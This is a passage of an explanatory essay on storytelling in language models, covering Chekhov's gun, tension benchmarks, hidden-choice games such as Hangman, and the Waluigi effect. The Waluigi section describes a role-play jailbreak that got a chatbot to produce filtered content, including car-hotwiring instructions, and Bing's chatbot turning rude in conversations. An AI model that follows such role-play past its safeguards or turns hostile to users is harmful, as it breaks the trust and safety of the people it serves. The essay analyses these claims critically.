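| People | Yes | 65 | 30 |
| People | No | 8 | 3 |

In this example, mentioning the bottles makes them more likely to matter, but they have no effect on the plot in 88 of the model's 100 stories. Chekhov's principle would then be a weak tendency, and weaker in the model than in people. If the bottles changed the plot equally often with both openings, the principle would be false for that model. Jan K's group ran no experiment of this kind. Chekhov was also giving playwrights advice, which they wouldn't need if objects on stage always mattered.

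The size of the difference matters because of the crud factor, Meehl's name for the tendency of everything to correlate with everything else to some degree. Jan K points out that two wine bottles make many things more likely, including a dinner party, a romantic date, a celebration and a history of alcoholism. So almost any change to a prompt will change the odds of almost any event.

Suppose the bottles raise the chance of a quarrel from 10 to 11 percent. With 1,000 stories from each opening, the typical sampling error is about 1.4 percentage points, enough to hide the difference. With 100,000 from each, the difference is about seven times the sampling error, so it would be easily statistically significant but still almost useless for steering a story. Jan K hoped that a few variables might account for most of these connections. For example, if we know the story is about a dinner party,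 the bottles may add little to our predictions.

### Setups and payoffs

Yun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test of Chekhov's gun in *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation*. They collected setups and their payoffs from human-written summaries of books. In *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, for instance, a boot disappears from Sir Henry's hotel room, and the reader later learns that the thief needed it to train the hound to follow Sir Henry's scent.

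Yun and colleagues cut each summary just before the payoff and had six instruction-tuned models continue it. Another language model gave the continuation 1 point if it implied the original payoff, 0.5 if it was neutral and 0 if it contradicted the payoff. With ordinary prompts, the models averaged between 0.48 and 0.66. Yun and colleagues report that many continuations were plausible sentences that ignored the setup. A program that kept a list of open setups and put the payoff that was due into the prompt raised the averages to between 0.78 and 0.94, but giving the model the payoff makes the task much easier.

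The scoring is stricter than Chekhov's principle. A model that found a different use for the boot would get a low score, even though the boot had become relevant. The collection also includes only setups that the story later resolves, so it can't show how often human authors leave setups unresolved.

Yun and colleagues also tested judgement by having models read a summary piece by piece and identify when a setup paid off. GPT-4.1 mini caught 58 percent of the payoffs when the prompt told it to watch for them. When it got the timing wrong, it was usually too early (235 times, against 17 too late). A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters caught 4.5 percent. In this study, weak judgement and weak writing went together.

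### Tension in model-written stories

Jan K described dramatic tension and tragedy as forces that work against anyone who tries to control a story. Suppose a user prompts a model with a story about brilliant and determined alignment researchers, hoping it will produce a solution to the alignment problem. The model may write that the researchers find a solution but overlook a flaw in it, which leads to a misaligned superintelligence. This possibility seriously concerned a group that hoped to simulate alignment research.

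*Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures a story's tension by how hard its ending is to guess. Starting 10 percent of the way through, a language model wrote 100 possible endings after each sentence, and another model counted how many failed to match the real one. After 91 percent of John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village," 45 of the 100 guesses were still wrong.

| Stories | Wrong guesses, whole story | Wrong guesses, last fifth | Score from a model using a writing rubric |
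|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 76.5% | 60.7% | 78.6 |
| Selected amateur stories | 69.3% | 31.1% | 60.9 |
| Unselected amateur stories | 65.6% | 37.5% | 45.8 |
| Top language models | 63.0% | 21.5% | 82 to 84 |

The largest difference is near the end, where most guesses about the models' stories were right. The last column comes from EQ-Bench, a creative writing benchmark in which Claude Sonnet 4 scores stories on 22 criteria, none of which directly concerns tension. Claude ranked the stories of three leading models, including GPT-5.2, above the magazine's, even though the models' stories had little tension.

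A language model may predict other models' stories well just because models write in similar ways. Sui and colleagues compared their measure with five expert readers' ratings of tension, and the two roughly agreed (a rank correlation of 0.66). But the readers rated only six stories, all generated, so this check doesn't show that the gap between human and model fiction is entirely a difference in tension.

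Earlier evidence supports the same conclusion. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024) compared the positions of five turning points in stories by people and by GPT-4. The last two came much earlier in GPT-4's stories, which were also less suspenseful, especially in the second half.

Dramatic tension therefore seems to be a weaker force in chat-trained models than Jan K feared. But a predictable story can still end badly, so we can't infer from these results what would happen to the alignment researchers. Base models, which the seminar was mainly about, may also behave differently.

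### Secrets that nobody has chosen

Tension often depends on a secret, such as who forged a letter. In generated text, the answer may not exist until the model writes it. The seminar group compared this to lazy rendering and called it gratuitous specification. If a generated story reveals on page ten that the brother forged the letter, that may still have been undecided on page nine, and any apparent clues in the earlier pages may be coincidences.

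*Role-Play with Large Language Models* considers a game of twenty questions in which the user gives up, asks the chatbot to reveal its object, and then regenerates the response. The chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its previous answers. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a web application that lets students try a reduced version of the game. The paper compares the chatbot's game to a variant described by the physicist John Wheeler, in which the players secretly agree not to choose an object and only have to keep their answers consistent.

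Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that this is unavoidable for any system that has access only to the public conversation. Suppose the pattern revealed so far is "LA_E" and the player guesses K. The answer should be yes if the secret word is "lake" and no if it is "late". But the conversation is the same in both cases, so the system cannot know which word it chose.

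The argument doesn't prove the paper's full theorem. It shows only that such a system can't remember a word picked at random. A program that always uses the word "lake" needs no memory, never contradicts itself and never has to reveal the word early. A language model could do something similar if the text of the conversation led its network to the same unwritten word at every turn. Experiments are needed to find out whether models do this.

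Baldelli and colleagues let models host Hangman for four turns and then made several copies of the conversation. In one copy they asked for the secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret was one particular word that fitted the clues. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the four alternatives. Four open models without private notes passed in 2 to 12 percent of games. In a similar game in which the model played a patient with an undisclosed illness, they passed in 2 to 26 percent.

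Private notes that carried over between turns raised the pass rate in Hangman to as much as 100 percent. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* had suggested a similar remedy in a footnote, having the chatbot record its object in a hidden monologue. But notes didn't help every model. Even with them, Qwen3 32B never passed more than 20 percent of the illness games.

*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler game. A user asks the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, and the model's side of the conversation confirms that it has one. The user then asks about each number in turn, in separate conversations. For an honest player with a number in mind, the ten probabilities of answering yes must add up to 1. For 11 of the 17 models, they added up to less than 0.05, because those models answered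 no to nearly every guess. Any single guess is probably wrong, so no is a sensible prediction each time, but answering no to all ten guesses rules out every number the model could have picked.

Three models had totals near 1, including the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with 1.085. That doesn't show that the models had chosen a number, because a program that answered yes to a random tenth of the questions would also total about 1. GPT-4o's total also depended on the range. It was 2.18 for numbers up to 3 and 0.08 for numbers up to 20. At a low temperature, GPT-4o answered yes to 7 in about 90 percent of conversations, much like the program that always plays "lake".

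In another game from the same study, GPT-4o had to think of an object and answer up to 250 comparison questions, such as whether the object was heavier than an elephant. It contradicted itself in 86.5 percent of games. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a stable hidden choice. But when they named the object in every question and gave the model the correct rankings of objects by weight, length and so on, it still contradicted itself in 72.5 percent of games, so a missing choice can't explain most of the contradictions.

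Consistent answers don't prove that a model playing twenty questions has chosen a word. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a benchmark that includes the game, a model loses if its answers contradict one another, but it can win without settling on a word. *Lying to Win* (2026) avoids this problem by having the model write down its selected object at every turn, so the choice is visible in the text.

### The Waluigi effect

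A chatbot's character can be undecided, like the object in twenty questions. A polite assistant may be sincere, or it may be a character only pretending to be polite. The Waluigi effect, the best-known claim built on the simulator vocabulary, is about the second possibility. It is named after Luigi's mean-spirited counterpart in Nintendo's games. According to Know Your Meme's *Waluigi Effect*, the phrase was in use on Twitter by 20 February 2023. Nardo (2023) developed it into a theory that March in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*.

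Nardo argues that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to bring out the exact opposite, for three reasons. First, rules tend to appear near violations of them. A forum that forbids any mention of pink elephants probably has members who keep mentioning them. Second, specifying a character's traits takes a lot of information, but reversing them takes very little. Once training has picked out an honest, polite character, little more is needed to specify a dishonest, rude one. Third, stories usually pair a hero with an opposite. In *101 Dalmatians*, the kind couple who love dogs soon meet Cruella de Vil, who wants to make coats out of them.

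Nardo uses this to explain jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules. In one of Nardo's prompts, the user plays a rebel who has come to free the chatbot from a tyrannical government, as in a dystopian novel. Nardo reports that the prompt produced material OpenAI had tried to filter out. A commenter who used a similar prompt got instructions for hotwiring a car, but the chatbot then refused other requests.

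Nardo also conjectured that these reversed characters, or waluigis, are attractors. A waluigi can behave well indefinitely, but a sincere luigi never behaves badly, so a single rude reply rules out the luigi. Nardo argued that a long enough conversation will therefore end with the waluigi.

A commenter showed with a toy example that this doesn't follow. Suppose a model gives equal weight to a luigi that is always polite and a waluigi that is rude half the time. A polite reply is twice as likely to come from the luigi, so each one lowers the waluigi's weight.

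| Polite replies so far | Weight of the waluigi | Chance that the next reply is rude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1/10 |
| 5 | 1/33 | 1/66 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | 1/2,050 |

The chance that the next reply is the first rude one shrinks so fast that even an endless conversation has only a 50 percent chance of containing a rude reply, which was the waluigi's initial weight.

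Another commenter pointed out that a limited context window changes the result. If the window holds only the last ten replies, the chance of a rude reply never falls below 1 in 2,050, so one eventually happens. If the waluigi stays rude from then on, the luigi never comes back. With room for 100 replies, however, the minimum chance would be about 1 in 2.5 × 10^30, far too small to explain anything people saw.

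Nardo conceded in the comments that the change to a waluigi isn't inevitable. A model can also get stuck elsewhere, for example by repeating one word forever. Other readers pointed out that fiction contains many good characters who pretend to be bad. Nardo agreed that the luigi therefore keeps some weight after a rude reply, but guessed that this weight is small.

Nardo's evidence was mainly published transcripts of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which turned rude in several conversations and was never seen to turn polite again. But people share strange conversations more often than ordinary ones. One commenter who had jailbroken ChatGPT found, without rigorous testing, that it went back to being a well-behaved assistant. Another suspected that poor fine-tuning explained Bing's behaviour, and saw ChatGPT as a model that training had made harder to manipulate.

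LessWrong's wiki entry, *Waluigi Effect*, counts most jailbreaks as examples of the effect. A jailbreak shows that a model can still misbehave, but not that training made misbehaviour easier to bring out, as the effect claims. Testing that claim requires a comparison with the same model before training, as one commenter proposed. The result may also depend on the trait. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* argues that training a model towards a simple trait shouldn't make the opposite trait easier to bring out if both are already common in the training data.

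*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats the effect as established and offers a mathematical mechanism for it. The mechanism shows how the effect could arise, but measurements are still needed to show whether it does.

Later studies of long conversations give some evidence against the attractor conjecture. Copies of Claude drifted towards spiritual themes, and Ko and Geiping's debating models drifted towards habits of their own. Neither study was designed to find waluigis, and both used assistants from 2025 or later. One of Nardo's commenters had predicted that the waluigi problem would mostly disappear once models had trained on many conversations in which an assistant stays helpful, because they could then follow that pattern instead of the plots of novels.
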